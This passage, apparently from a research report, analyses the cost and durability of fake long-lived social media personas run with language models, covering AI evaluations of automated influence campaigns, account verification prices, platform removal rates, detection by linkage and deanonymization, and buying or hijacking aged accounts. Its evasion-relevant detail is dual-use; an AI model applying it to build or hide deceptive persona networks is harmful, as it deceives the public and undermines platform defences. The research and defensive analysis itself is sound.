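where adherence and intensity run from 1 to 5 and the marker is 1 if the reply contains typical cues for its position. A moderate who expresses moderate views perfectly but mildly, with an intensity of 2, gets 3.7. An extremist who does equally well at full intensity gets 4.6. Moderates therefore score lower partly because of how the formula works. And when Olejnik measured how much each persona's score varied across discussions, the two least stable were both extremists.

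The lack of human raters is a larger weakness. The judging model didn't obviously favour its own replies, which scored lowest on fidelity, but there is no evidence that a reply it scores 4 would fool a forum's regulars. Olejnik cites separate work in which people told AI-written election disinformation from human text only 42 percent of the time, but that is evidence about single messages and little evidence about a persona the regulars have talked to for a year.

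Olejnik lists five things an automated operation would need: a capable model, persona descriptions, memory, rules for deciding when to act, and a connection to the platforms. The experiment tested the first two. It can't support the paper's claim that small models keep a persona steady "over time", because each reply was generated from scratch and didn't have to agree with earlier ones. At five posts a day, 180 replies would cover 36 days, while two years would take 3,650 posts.

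### Remembering two years of small talk

The most obvious way to keep a persona consistent is to have the model reread all its earlier posts before writing each new one. This is cheap at first, but the record grows with every post. After n posts of 100 tokens each, the model has reread about 100 × n²/2 tokens, so doubling the persona's life quadruples the total cost. Rereading comes to 166 million tokens in the first year, which costs $333 before any discount for repeated text. The second year costs another $999, bringing the total to more than the $912 that a human writer would have earned over the two years.

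An operator can store a short profile of the persona, as one network detected in 2025 did, and have the model read only that instead of the full record. A 2,000-token profile adds about $7 a year, however old the persona gets. But after two years the full record is 365,000 tokens long, so the profile has room for only about half a percent of it. It will probably mention the sons but may leave out the landlord. The operator can also have software search the old posts and give the model the few that seem relevant. This costs about as much as the profile and works as long as the search finds the right posts.

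The cost of upkeep can therefore stay roughly flat as a persona ages, as assumed in the earlier formula, but keeping it flat means that the model loses some details of the persona's past. Human writers forget details too, especially when a persona changes hands. No study described here compares how often people and models contradict a persona's past, so it is hard to say which is worse.

If one post in a thousand contradicts something the persona said before, the chance of getting through 3,650 posts without a contradiction is about 2.6 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the rate would have to be lower than one in 71,000. Short experiments can't establish rates that low. Olejnik found no refusals in a sample of 11,520 and used a standard rule for such cases, which puts the true rate below 3/11,520, or 0.026 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If an equally large test had found no contradictions,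 the true rate could still be high enough to give a two-year persona with 3,650 posts about a 60 percent chance of at least one.

Most contradictions go unnoticed, and genuine people contradict themselves too, so a persona is less likely to be exposed than to contain a contradiction. Still, an operator with hundreds of old personas should expect some of them to contain mistakes.

A persona can also drift without getting any fact wrong, if its opinions shift or it slowly takes on the tone of whatever it reads. Olejnik describes a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues, who gave models a standard 40-item questionnaire about personal values in the middle of short artificial conversations. Most of the models were less stable than people, particularly when playing a character. Olejnik, by contrast, found that personas stay almost too consistent. The findings may differ because Olejnik scored the traits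 that the instructions named, while a values questionnaire also covers things that a short description leaves open. If so, a persona's views on immigration could stay rigid while its views on religion or money change from month to month.

Newer models may drift less. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found significantly less drift in character over long interactions than it had seen in other recent models. That finding concerns Claude's own character in simulated conversations, so the improvement helps an operator only if it carries over to an invented character whose conversations are sometimes months apart.

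Olejnik suggests using the rigidity to detect the operator's accounts, by looking for ones whose stance and rhetoric hardly vary across very different discussions. But the study didn't measure how consistent real users are, and many people have made the same point in the same tone for ten years.

### When the model changes

A persona may outlast the model behind it. Olejnik notes that several GPT-3-generation models were retired in January 2024 and the GPT-4.5 preview in July 2025. An operator who relied on one of these had to move every persona to something else, whatever stage it had reached.

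Olejnik ran identical persona descriptions on four models. The results suggest that a persona's political stance and tone would probably survive a move from one model to another, but its length and vocabulary might not. This is an inference, because the experiment compared the models side by side and didn't switch a persona between them. When answering original posts, one model came within 20 percent of the target length a quarter of the time, and another only 3 percent of the time. The choice of model explained 38 percent of the variation in this measure, and 47 percent when the task was to rebut a comment. In rebuttals, it also explained about a third of the variation in a measure of how varied the wording was.

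Olejnik seems right that these surface features are poor guides to whether readers find an account authentic. Few people would notice that a forum friend's comments had become 40 percent longer, but software could easily detect the change and compare it across accounts. When a human writer leaves, only the few personas that writer ran change voice. If an operator moves 500 personas to a new model in the same week, all 500 may change together, which could give a platform the kind of shared link that leads to correlated removal.

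Keeping a copy of an open-weight model avoids the switch, because nobody else can withdraw that copy. The drawback is that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date. A persona that runs in 2028 on a model trained in 2025 has to get three years of films, prices and politicians from text the operator supplies with each request. The extra text adds to the cost of processing input, which is already most of the bill.

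### How much direction a campaign still needs

Running a persona also involves deciding what it is for, noticing when a platform changes its rules, replacing the persona if the platform suspends it and keeping it out of threads where the operator's other personas are posting. If a person still has to do all this, the saving is much smaller than 36-fold.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced an evaluation in which a model tries to run a whole influence operation on simulated social media, against moderators and hostile replies. In one of the two scenarios, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, with reduced training against harmful requests, to measure ability rather than willingness.

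Mythos Preview met 59.5 percent of 70 success criteria in the voting scenario and 42.1 percent in the other, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the evaluation. Anthropic judged that the model still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It was much better at writing for a persona than at managing one, and it was also weak at managing networks of personas, coordinating their posts, and deceiving people on a large scale.

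Anthropic has since made the test harder and repeated it twice. In the July version, used with Claude Opus 5, a model had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could create accounts. It could read the replies to its posts, and the operator might change the campaign's objective halfway through. Each model attempted each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differed in the number of personas and platforms and the length of the campaign. Opus 5's median scores at the highest level were 23.5 and 26 out of 32. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for "many" steps of a real campaign, compared with "most" in the April assessment.

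On 1 September, Anthropic published scores of 29.5 and 28.5 for the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, had scored 24 and 23.5 on the same test. The April scores were based on different criteria, so they aren't comparable with these, but the finding about Mythos Preview no longer describes what the best models can do.

Anthropic's framework for harmful manipulation has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally take several skilled people. It reaches the higher one if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with the higher threshold, but the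 company called the result inconclusive.

It gave two reasons. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and another Claude model simulated the targets. A simulated user can't show whether a real one would come to trust a persona, or would still hold the new belief a month later. Both are fair reasons for doubt, although scores that close to the maximum could also understate what the models can do. Anthropic was also assessing its own product. The versions of these models with full safety training refused both scenarios, so the scores describe what an operator might get from an equally capable model without such training.

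Anthropic doesn't define the 10 percent figure in working hours, but for a rough calculation, suppose it means that a person does a tenth of the work that a human writer used to do. That is nine hours a year, or $46 at $5 an hour. Adding the model's $13 brings upkeep to about $58, roughly an eighth of the cost of a human writer. If the person still does half the work, the total is $241, which is more than half the cost of a human writer. One full-time worker could write for about 22 personas, or supervise about 220 at the 10 percent level. The second number is in the same range as the 300 profiles per operator that a member of Team Jorge boasted about in 2022, though those profiles had much thinner histories.

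It is less clear how these results apply to personas kept for years. The simulated campaigns lasted only several weeks. A campaign also gives a model constant feedback to react to, such as replies, bans and audience figures. For most of a long-lived persona's existence, hardly anything happens, and the operator needs it to stay dull and likeable without a target to hit. A model's success at running a busy campaign may not be strong evidence that it can do this.

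### Cost, cadence and iteration

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that new AI systems can help overcome the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of influence operations run by people. It illustrates those limits with the Internet Research Agency's Twitter activity around the 2016 US election, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

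They are concerned about what they call malicious swarms. These are groups of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Keeping persistent identities and memories is the persona problem, and Anthropic tried to measure how much human oversight is needed.

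The claim about cost has the most support, at least for writing. List prices and Olejnik's experiment both show that suitable text has become very cheap to produce. But the 2016 example is an odd illustration, because if 1 percent of users saw most of the content, the problem was reach, and making posts cheaper doesn't by itself widen their audience. The agency could also already afford human writers to keep personas going for years. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't attribute its results entirely to technical shortcomings, and that it also aimed to sow distrust.

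Cadence means how often and how steadily an operation can act. Software can plainly post at any hour, every day of the year. Schroeder and colleagues project that swarms could settle in communities for long periods and gradually change their language and identity. This is the part of the article most relevant to long-lived personas, but neither Olejnik's single replies nor Anthropic's simulated weeks test it. A persona that poses as one person can't use most of the extra speed, because it has to post about as often as a person with a job would. The operation gains instead by running more personas and never missing a month.

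Iteration is the most speculative of the three. The article suggests that swarms could run millions of small comparisons between messages and spread the winners at machine speed, provided they get enough usable signals from their audience. It says the wider ways swarms could harm democracy depend on how platforms rank content and what they reward. Rapid testing is at least plausible for disposable accounts. But a persona valued for two years of consistency can't try out a new personality every week, and the more an operator adjusts it to recent results, the less its history reads like one person's.

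## Why removal now decides the price

Once a language model does the writing, most of the cost of a two-year persona is phone numbers, internet connections and money spent on personas that don't last. In the earlier example, with upkeep of $4 a month and a removal rate of 5 percent, each persona that survives two years costs about $196. Doubling the price of the writing to $2 a month would raise that to about $244, while doubling the removal rate would raise it to about $468. Halving the removal rate would lower it to about $135. The removal rate therefore affects the cost more than any price a model provider is likely to charge. So far, this report has only assumed that rate.

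### What a phone number costs

Researchers know much more about the price of opening an account. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and sellers offer phone numbers that can receive those codes. The Cambridge index, which supplied the 50-cent setup cost used earlier, tracks what these sellers charge. Its researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index takes its prices from four of those ten at any one time. For each platform and country, a script collects the price of one verification and how many are in stock.

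The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index weights its average prices by the number of verifications in stock, according to its *Methodology*. If sellers had 900 verifications at 10 cents and 100 at $1, the average would be 19 cents. The first version, released in July 2024, covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025, analyses a year of this data. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the main results. One verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. The average was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. Prices also differed by platform, from about 8 cents for Meta and 10 cents for X to 89 cents for Telegram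 and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These differences hardly affect the price of a persona that lasts two years. Japan's average price is about 60 times Russia's, but if 5 percent of personas are removed each month and upkeep is $4 a month, each survivor would cost about $211 at the Japanese price and $194 at the Russian one. At 20 percent removal, the gap widens to about $5,260 against $4,230 because the operator has to register many more personas for each survivor.

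The researchers also looked at prices on eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, while prices on Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections. The researchers suggest this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone posing as a local voter needs a local number. That is plausible, though the index doesn't record who is buying or why.

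The increase is only 11 to 15 cents an account, so it is more useful as a sign of demand than as an obstacle. It also reflects late buyers, since anyone preparing two-year-old personas for the same election would have bought verifications long before those 30 days. A price rise like this therefore doesn't show how many operators prepare that far ahead.

Each of these prices covers receiving one code. The platform may still block the account, as The Jerusalem Post noted in its report on the *Science* paper. Registration can also fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent with another. They attribute much of the difference to virtual phone numbers, which many platforms can now recognise.

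Prices are also low because buyers share SIM cards. One card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so each buyer pays for a small part of it. If a platform asks for a second code a year later, the operator needs the same number again, and the index lists no price for keeping a number.

### How long fake accounts last

The most direct measurements of removal come from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Since 2019 it has repeatedly bought fake engagement, such as likes and followers, and checked how much of it the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round. Between September and November 2025, the researchers bought engagement for 126 of their own posts on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it, and checked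 five weeks after the purchase which ones still existed.

The last column below converts their results to monthly rates, assuming that the risk stayed the same throughout the five weeks.

| Platform | Accounts gone after five weeks | Equivalent monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 94% |
| X | 82% | 77% |
| YouTube | 55% | 50% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 50% |
| Facebook | 39% | 35% |
| Instagram | 22% | 19% |
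| TikTok | 4% | 3.5% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put average removal at 50.4 percent, compared with 20 percent in 2021, 14 percent in 2022 and 13 percent in 2024. The 50.4 percent is the plain average of the seven platforms' rates, not the share of the 30,011 accounts that disappeared. (Their summary says X removed only about half of its fake accounts, but the average is 50.4 only if X's figure is 82.) Without VKontakte, a Russian platform, the average is 43 percent, still about three times the 2024 figure. An operator who began in 2024 and assumed that removal would stay that low would have been badly wrong within a year.

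The study also shows that an account's price is a poor guide to how long it will last. Its researchers argue that high prices partly reflect a platform's efforts to keep out fake accounts. That fits VKontakte, where a ready-made account cost about 70 euro cents. But X removed most of the test accounts, although an account there cost little more than one cent, while TikTok removed almost none, and an account there cost about seven cents. Prices may reflect how hard it is to register an account, which can be easy even on a platform that removes fakes quickly.

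These rates can't be applied to a persona kept for years. At Facebook's rate, about one account in 30,000 would survive for two years, and at X's rate fewer than one in a quadrillion, but old fake accounts are plainly more common than that. The accounts in the test had just delivered likes and comments in bulk to paying strangers, which is fairly easy to detect, while a persona in its warm-up period posts about ordinary topics such as gardening. The researchers don't give the accounts' ages, so the test can't show whether older ones did better.

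Sellers of engagement may not mind losing accounts that have already delivered it. VKontakte removed 96 percent of the accounts, but about 70 percent of the engagement bought there was still online after four weeks. Bluesky removed more than half the accounts and none of the engagement. Removal is a much greater loss for a persona valued for its history, because the replacement starts with none.

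User reports made little difference. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts after the five weeks, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5 percent. This conflicts less with X's 82 percent than it seems to, because the accounts left to report were ones its systems had already missed. In the 2019 round, NATO StratCom COE found that more than 95 percent of reported accounts were still active three weeks later.

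Two older studies cover longer periods and suggest lower removal rates. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (2018) examined spam campaigns that advertised phone numbers on five social networks. Six months after the data collection, 68.7 percent of the accounts were still there, which implies a removal rate of at most about 6 percent a month. About 35 percent of the suspended accounts had lasted less than a day after their first post, and the longest-lasting one had been active for 158 days.

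*Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) followed accounts that resembled or interacted with a Turkish state-linked network that Twitter had already taken down. Over the next year, Twitter suspended 2,454 of these accounts, about 31 percent, or roughly 3 percent a month. At that rate, 48 percent would survive two years, and a surviving persona with upkeep of $4 a month would cost about $146. But some of the accounts may have belonged to ordinary users, in which case the fake ones were suspended at a higher rate. The fake ones had also escaped the first takedown, so they may have been harder to catch than the network as a whole.

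No published study seems to have registered fake personas, followed them for two years or more and counted how many survived. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* may come closest, with records of 212,000 bots that pushed slogans into Twitter's trending topics between 2015 and 2022. But the data includes only accounts that took part in such an attack, so it leaves out any that Twitter removed before they were used.

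Studies that start from the accounts a platform has caught have a similar problem. If the average caught account is three years old, most fakes may last three years, or the networks investigators found may have happened to include a few old ones.

Researchers can also easily mistake silence for removal. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024) found that propaganda accounts had shorter lives than ordinary ones, but measured a life as the time between the first and last messages the researchers saw. By that measure, an operator who stopped using an account would shorten its life just as removal would. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) looked at Twitter accounts that people had checked with Botometer, a public tool for spotting bots. Accounts that kept posting were later suspended slightly more often than ones that had gone quiet.

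Platforms could settle much of this, but the figures they publish are too incomplete to do so. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, Meta reports how many accounts it removes from Facebook but not from Instagram, X's latest report covers 2024, and YouTube and Bluesky publish only partial annual figures. TikTok gives the most detail, including reports on individual influence operations.

Even a complete count of removals wouldn't give a removal rate, because nobody knows how many fake accounts remain. Research done with a platform's help has the same gap. For *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), Appel, Kim and colleagues had unusual access to Meta's data on 49 networks the company had removed. They warn that Meta may never have caught some other networks, and may not have kept data on some it caught.

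The assumed 5 percent a month is therefore close to the rates in the older studies and on TikTok in 2025, but far below the rates on the other platforms that year. A careful operator's personas might last longer than any of these accounts, but nobody has shown how much longer.

### Losing a whole network

In the earlier example, an operator whose 342 personas can only be lost together, at a risk of 5 percent a month, has a 71 percent chance of losing them all within two years. The average cost per surviving persona is still $196, but it combines two very different outcomes. An operator who keeps all 342 has spent $33,000, or about $97 each, while one who loses them all has spent about $14,000 on average.

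Linked losses can more than double what an operator pays for a dependable supply of personas, even if the removal rate stays the same. Suppose an operator wants to be 95 percent sure of having at least 100 personas in two years. If each persona is lost independently, starting with about 390 is enough, at an expected cost of about $22,000. If personas are lost a whole network at a time, the operator needs nine unrelated networks of 100, which cost about $51,000. Each network would also need its own equipment and staff, which the $4 upkeep doesn't fully cover.

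Real networks probably fall in between. If each persona faces a 2.5 percent monthly risk and the whole network faces another 2.5 percent, the average loss is still about 5 percent a month. An operator who starts with 342 personas then has a 46 percent chance of ending up with none and a 54 percent chance of keeping about 186.

Twitter's purges of the Turkish trend bots show how uneven losses can be. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* reports six purges after June 2018 in its abstract and seven in its introduction. A purge here is a month in which Twitter removed or locked at least 2,000 of the bots. The operators soon replaced the lost accounts with others created years earlier. Each purge cost them only as much as the replacements did, so an operator with many old accounts in reserve could keep going.

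Several details can link one operator's personas, and the registration date is among the hardest to change. *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* looked for days on which unusually many of the Twitter accounts in a large 2020 US election dataset had been created. Accounts from those days behaved more alike than other accounts did, agreed more on divisive issues and were more likely to be bots. Registering a batch of accounts on one day is a cheap way to age them, but the accounts will always share that date. The researchers don't think a date is enough to justify a suspension, since many honest people join on the same day, but they suggest that platforms could use it to limit an account's reach.

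A few exposed accounts can also lead to many others. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021) describes a system trained on known Russian-sponsored troll accounts on Reddit, which flagged 1,248 of 53,763 suspicious accounts as similar. Of those flagged, 66 had been created on the same day as known trolls, 359 had used at least one of the known trolls' ten most characteristic keywords, and 298 had been suspended or deleted by the time of the study. Each clue covered only a minority of the flagged accounts, so an investigator relying on any one of them would have missed most of the group.

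Payments and model providers' records can link personas too. In the NATO study, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace four of ten cryptocurrency payments to the sellers of fake engagement. The other six went through services that mix many customers' money. A company that hosts a language model can use its logs to connect even personas that never mention one another in public. It can close the operator's account, but only the platforms can remove the personas. Those removals can be sudden, as when a Chinese operation lost almost 200 accounts within days.

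Wording and timing are more visible. In late 2024, Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online networks, uncovered a network of more than 500 Telegram accounts, which it describes in *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025). The accounts posed as ordinary people, such as US citizens living near the southern border, and commented from a pro-Russian point of view. A language model probably wrote the comments, since some profiles accidentally included the prompt used to generate them.

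In December 2024, a Telegram channel about immigration from Latin America posted a video of a Peruvian police officer carrying out a drug raid dressed as the Grinch. Within minutes, the network had posted 28 indignant comments about misplaced government priorities, some of which mentioned Ukraine. It left another 45 comments about US immigration policy and the Israel–Hamas war under an advertisement for skincare. Accounts in the network also used the same profile pictures, changed their profiles at the same time and used similar phrases.

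Some users complained about bots, and channel administrators deleted comments and banned accounts. Yet Graphika reported that the network was still active in December 2025, about a year after its discovery. Finding a link between personas makes it possible to remove them together, but someone still has to act on it. An administrator's ban also covers only one channel, so an account can keep posting in other channels after users in one have stopped believing it.

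### What a long record gives away

A persona becomes more valuable as its record grows, but each post also gives investigators something to compare with other accounts. Reading all those posts used to take more time than most investigators could justify. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this reading and comparison.

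Their main system first uses a model to summarise what each account reveals about its owner, such as interests, work and habits. It then searches for accounts with similar summaries, and a model picks the most likely match from a shortlist. Finally, the system ranks its guesses by confidence so the user can keep only the best ones. For each test, the researchers report precision, which is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall, which is the share of all possible matches that it finds.

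The test most relevant to long-lived personas used 5,000 Reddit users. The researchers split each user's comments into an earlier and a later set, with a one-year gap between them, and had the system find the matching later set among 10,000 candidates. At 99 percent precision, it correctly matched about a third of the users, with roughly 1,670 correct matches and 17 wrong ones. An older method, which compared only the communities where people posted, found almost no matches even when the researchers accepted more errors.

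In another test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 candidates. Recall was 45.1 percent at 99 percent precision, compared with 0.1 percent for the older method. They also asked a model with web access to identify the people behind edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 a profile. That is far less than the $196 it might cost to produce a two-year-old persona, although checking every account on a large platform would still be expensive.

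Recall rose with the amount people had written. The researchers compared users' comments in a general film forum with those in more specialised ones. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned only one of the same films in both places and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more. This is probably the best evidence that a longer record makes an account easier to link, though people who discuss a lot of films may be easier to recognise for other reasons.

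These tests are easier than a platform's real task, because every account in them had a match to find. In practice most accounts don't. Lermen and colleagues show how this affects precision:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is how often the system picks the wrong match for an account that has one, and FPIR is how often it picks a match for an account that has none.

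Suppose a platform checks 100,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to somebody with a second account. If the system correctly links a third of those 1,000 but wrongly links 1 percent of the other 99,000, it produces about 333 correct links and 990 wrong ones, even if FMR is zero. Only a quarter of its links are right. For nine out of ten to be right, it could wrongly link at most about one in 2,700 of the accounts without a match.

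A system can avoid many of these errors by guessing less often. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. But a correct link shows only that two accounts have the same owner. Many people keep a second account to ask about their health or divorce, so the platform would still need evidence of deception before suspending anyone.

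The larger uncertainty is whether the results carry over to invented people. The researchers tested accounts of real users, whose interests and personal details came from one actual life. A fake persona's details come from a description somebody wrote, and the descriptions of two personas run by the same operator may have nothing in common. The method relies mainly on what people say rather than how they say it, so it might miss similarities in style between personas that use the same language model. It seems better suited to recognising a persona that returns on a new account after a ban, if the operator has kept its life story. The researchers similarly compare their test with the one-year gap to linking an abandoned account to a new one.

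Platforms and researchers can also examine old posts with methods that didn't exist when the operator published them. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* used accounts that Reddit had already exposed to find others in data collected earlier. A persona that is two years old in 2028 will have posts written with a 2026 model, and a platform can examine them with 2028 tools. One better detector could therefore expose personas of many ages in the same week, which a constant monthly removal rate doesn't allow for. Deleting the old posts would make them harder to examine, but it would also destroy the record that gave the account its value.

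### Judging accounts one at a time

It is harder to say how well platforms can recognise a single fake persona that they can't link to any others, because the evidence on current language models is thin and much of it is indirect. Olejnik cited a figure for how often people recognise AI-written disinformation, but it doesn't show how well software recognises posts from 2026 models.

In a small comparison for the NATO study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought the same amount of fake engagement for AI-generated posts as for handmade ones. It arrived faster on the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, and faster on the handmade ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. They take the second result as a sign that those three platforms are better at restricting automated AI content. That is possible, but delivery speed also depends on the sellers, so this is weak evidence that a platform can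 recognise AI-generated posts.

The study also includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra compared accounts from 2018–2023 with accounts from 2024 and 2025. The older ones posted repetitively and mostly interacted with one another, while the newer ones posted less, wrote comments that suited the conversation and had more contact with real users. In one discussion, about Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22 percent of 3,622 profiles as fake. Cyabra's own analysts reviewed the differences between older and newer accounts. The study gives no error rates, so it is unclear how many of the 22 percent were real people or how many fakes Cyabra missed.

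If newer fake accounts do mix more with real users, investigators can rely less on finding a closed group of accounts that mostly talk to one another, and may have to look for other signs of coordination. The Turkish trend bots, for example, stood out because they acted together. On 19 May 2022, 1,666 of them deleted their tweets within the same minute. Elmas, who studied the bots, says many are hard for ordinary bot detectors to find because they posted nothing except the meaningless tweets they used to promote a slogan.

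## Buying, borrowing or faking a past

An operator who needs a two-year-old account can buy one instead of waiting two years. An account keeps its registration date, old posts, followers and most of its scores when it changes hands. In the earlier example, growing a two-year-old persona cost about $196. If a seller offers an account of the same age for $20, the operator can meet a two-year age requirement for $20. The resale price therefore caps what a longevity check can cost an attacker, however long honest newcomers have to wait.

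This matters most for attackers in a hurry, who can get past a six-month rule with only money and a willing seller.

The cap is higher than the advertised price because some purchases fail. If P is the price and d is the share of accounts that arrive suspended, already sold to someone else or otherwise useless, each working account costs P/(1 − d). For a $20 account, a failure rate of 20 percent raises the cost to $25, and a rate of 90 percent raises it to $200, slightly more than it costs to grow the persona. A very large order might also push the price up, since nobody can make more two-year-old accounts today.

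Consistency is harder to buy than age, activity or standing. The account's old posts established a character the buyer didn't choose, so the buyer must either keep playing that character or drop it and hope nobody reads them.

Besides buying accounts, operators can take over real people's accounts, rename accounts they already hold, or set up a new front and attach it to records other people made. They can also combine these methods, for example by renaming an account they bought or stole.

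### What age adds to the price

Merchants were selling aged accounts long before language models could write convincing posts. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied 27 merchants who appeared to have registered 10–20 percent of the accounts Twitter later flagged as spam. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought about 120,000 accounts over ten months, usually in lots of 1,000. Merchants filled 90 percent of the orders within three days.

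Sellers stockpiled accounts months ahead and advertised some as "pre-aged". Buyers wanted these because Twitter would disable a new account on weak signs of misbehaviour but needed much stronger evidence against an older one, to avoid harming legitimate users. The study gives no separate price for aged accounts, but prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents with a median of 4 cents, so age can't have added much to the price.

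Recent asking prices are far higher, but the accounts often come with followers. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts advertised on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median price was $157, although the paper's conclusion gives $120. The median varied greatly by platform.

| Platform | Median asking price | Median followers advertised |
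|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 |
| X | $17 | 3,077 |
| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 |

Only 40 percent of the listings gave a follower count, so the two columns describe partly different accounts. That may be why Facebook accounts look like a bargain. The prices also don't isolate the value of age, and more than 70 percent of the accounts that Beluri and colleagues could examine were created in the previous three and a half years.

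Asking prices may also be much higher than what buyers pay. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) found 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount on one large marketplace. These sales averaged $731, while the average asking price was $5,400. They suspect they mostly saw sales of smaller, cheaper accounts, which would explain part of the gap.

The clearest price for an account's age comes from a single advertisement in *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey by the security company DomainTools of sites that sell accounts. The seller charged $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one. Five new accounts cost $40 and five old ones $95, so age added $11 per account either way. Another site offered three-month-old email accounts for 6.6 yuan, less than a dollar. DomainTools doesn't report how old the "old" X accounts were or whether any of them worked, so the $11 is only a rough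 guide.

Still, an extra $11 is believable. An idle account needs no posts, so its only cost is registration, which came to $1.71 per two-year survivor in the earlier example. A seller charging that much extra could make a good profit, but not if 20 percent of the accounts disappeared each month.

Buying the 500 older accounts in the Team Jorge example at $20 each would have cost $10,000, compared with about $98,000 to grow them with language models. The purchased accounts would have come with whatever names, languages and histories the seller had.

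The buyer also has to trust the seller. Eight of the merchants in the 2013 study tried to pass off duplicates, and one tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. Merchants resold 6 percent of the purchased accounts to somebody else, typically within five days. Accounts can also lose their value all at once. After Thomas and colleagues worked out how the merchants registered accounts, Twitter disabled 95 percent of the accounts the researchers had traced to them. Immediately afterwards, 90 percent of the accounts the researchers bought arrived already suspended. Prices hardly moved, so the cost of a working account rose about tenfold.

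Failure seems to have been less common in 2024. About 20 percent of the advertised accounts that Beluri and colleagues checked were no longer active. The share ranged from 5 percent on YouTube to 48 percent on TikTok. They counted these as successes for the platforms, but some owners may have deleted or renamed their accounts.

### Taking over a real person's account

Some accounts on sale have real pasts because they belonged to real people. According to DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025), sellers often get aged accounts through data breaches, phishing and other takeovers. The posts from before the theft are genuine, so even a very good detector of invented personas would find nothing wrong with them.

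Theft also avoids the limit on supply. Sellers who register their own accounts can offer only as many two-year-old accounts as they opened two years ago, but millions of people have opened accounts and forgotten them. The risk is that the owner notices and asks for the account back. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) suggests that this may be why some accounts go quiet for a long time before they change identity, since owners who have stopped using an account are unlikely to reclaim it.

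A thief who needs an account only briefly can risk the owner noticing, but a persona meant to argue about politics for months needs an account its owner doesn't check. Hackers took over popular YouTube channels, including that of the Chilean musician Aisack, made them look like official Tesla channels and used them for bitcoin schemes.

It can be hard to tell stolen accounts from fakes built for sale. DomainTools calls the sale of old Reddit accounts with high karma "near-certain evidence" of theft, because earning karma takes years of genuine participation. That argument was stronger when a person had to write every comment. A seller could now earn the karma by using a language model to write comments, so some of these accounts may be fakes.

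### New names on old accounts

In 2015, a Twitter account posing as an attractive woman posted romantic quotations in Turkish and collected 40,000 followers. Its owner sold it on an underground forum. The buyer deleted the old tweets, renamed the account "Vote and Fraud", changed its picture and description, and used it to attack Vote and Beyond, a pro-opposition organisation, during that year's Turkish elections. In September 2022 the account still had 34,000 followers.

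Elmas and colleagues call this misleading repurposing. They define it as changing an account so much that it represents a new identity or purpose, while misleading the public about its history. An operator can also do this without buying anything. Elmas and colleagues cite a troll account called "Blacks4DTrump" that grew from 1,200 to 9,000 followers, deleted all its tweets after 11 months and came back as a far-right, anti-Islamist American.

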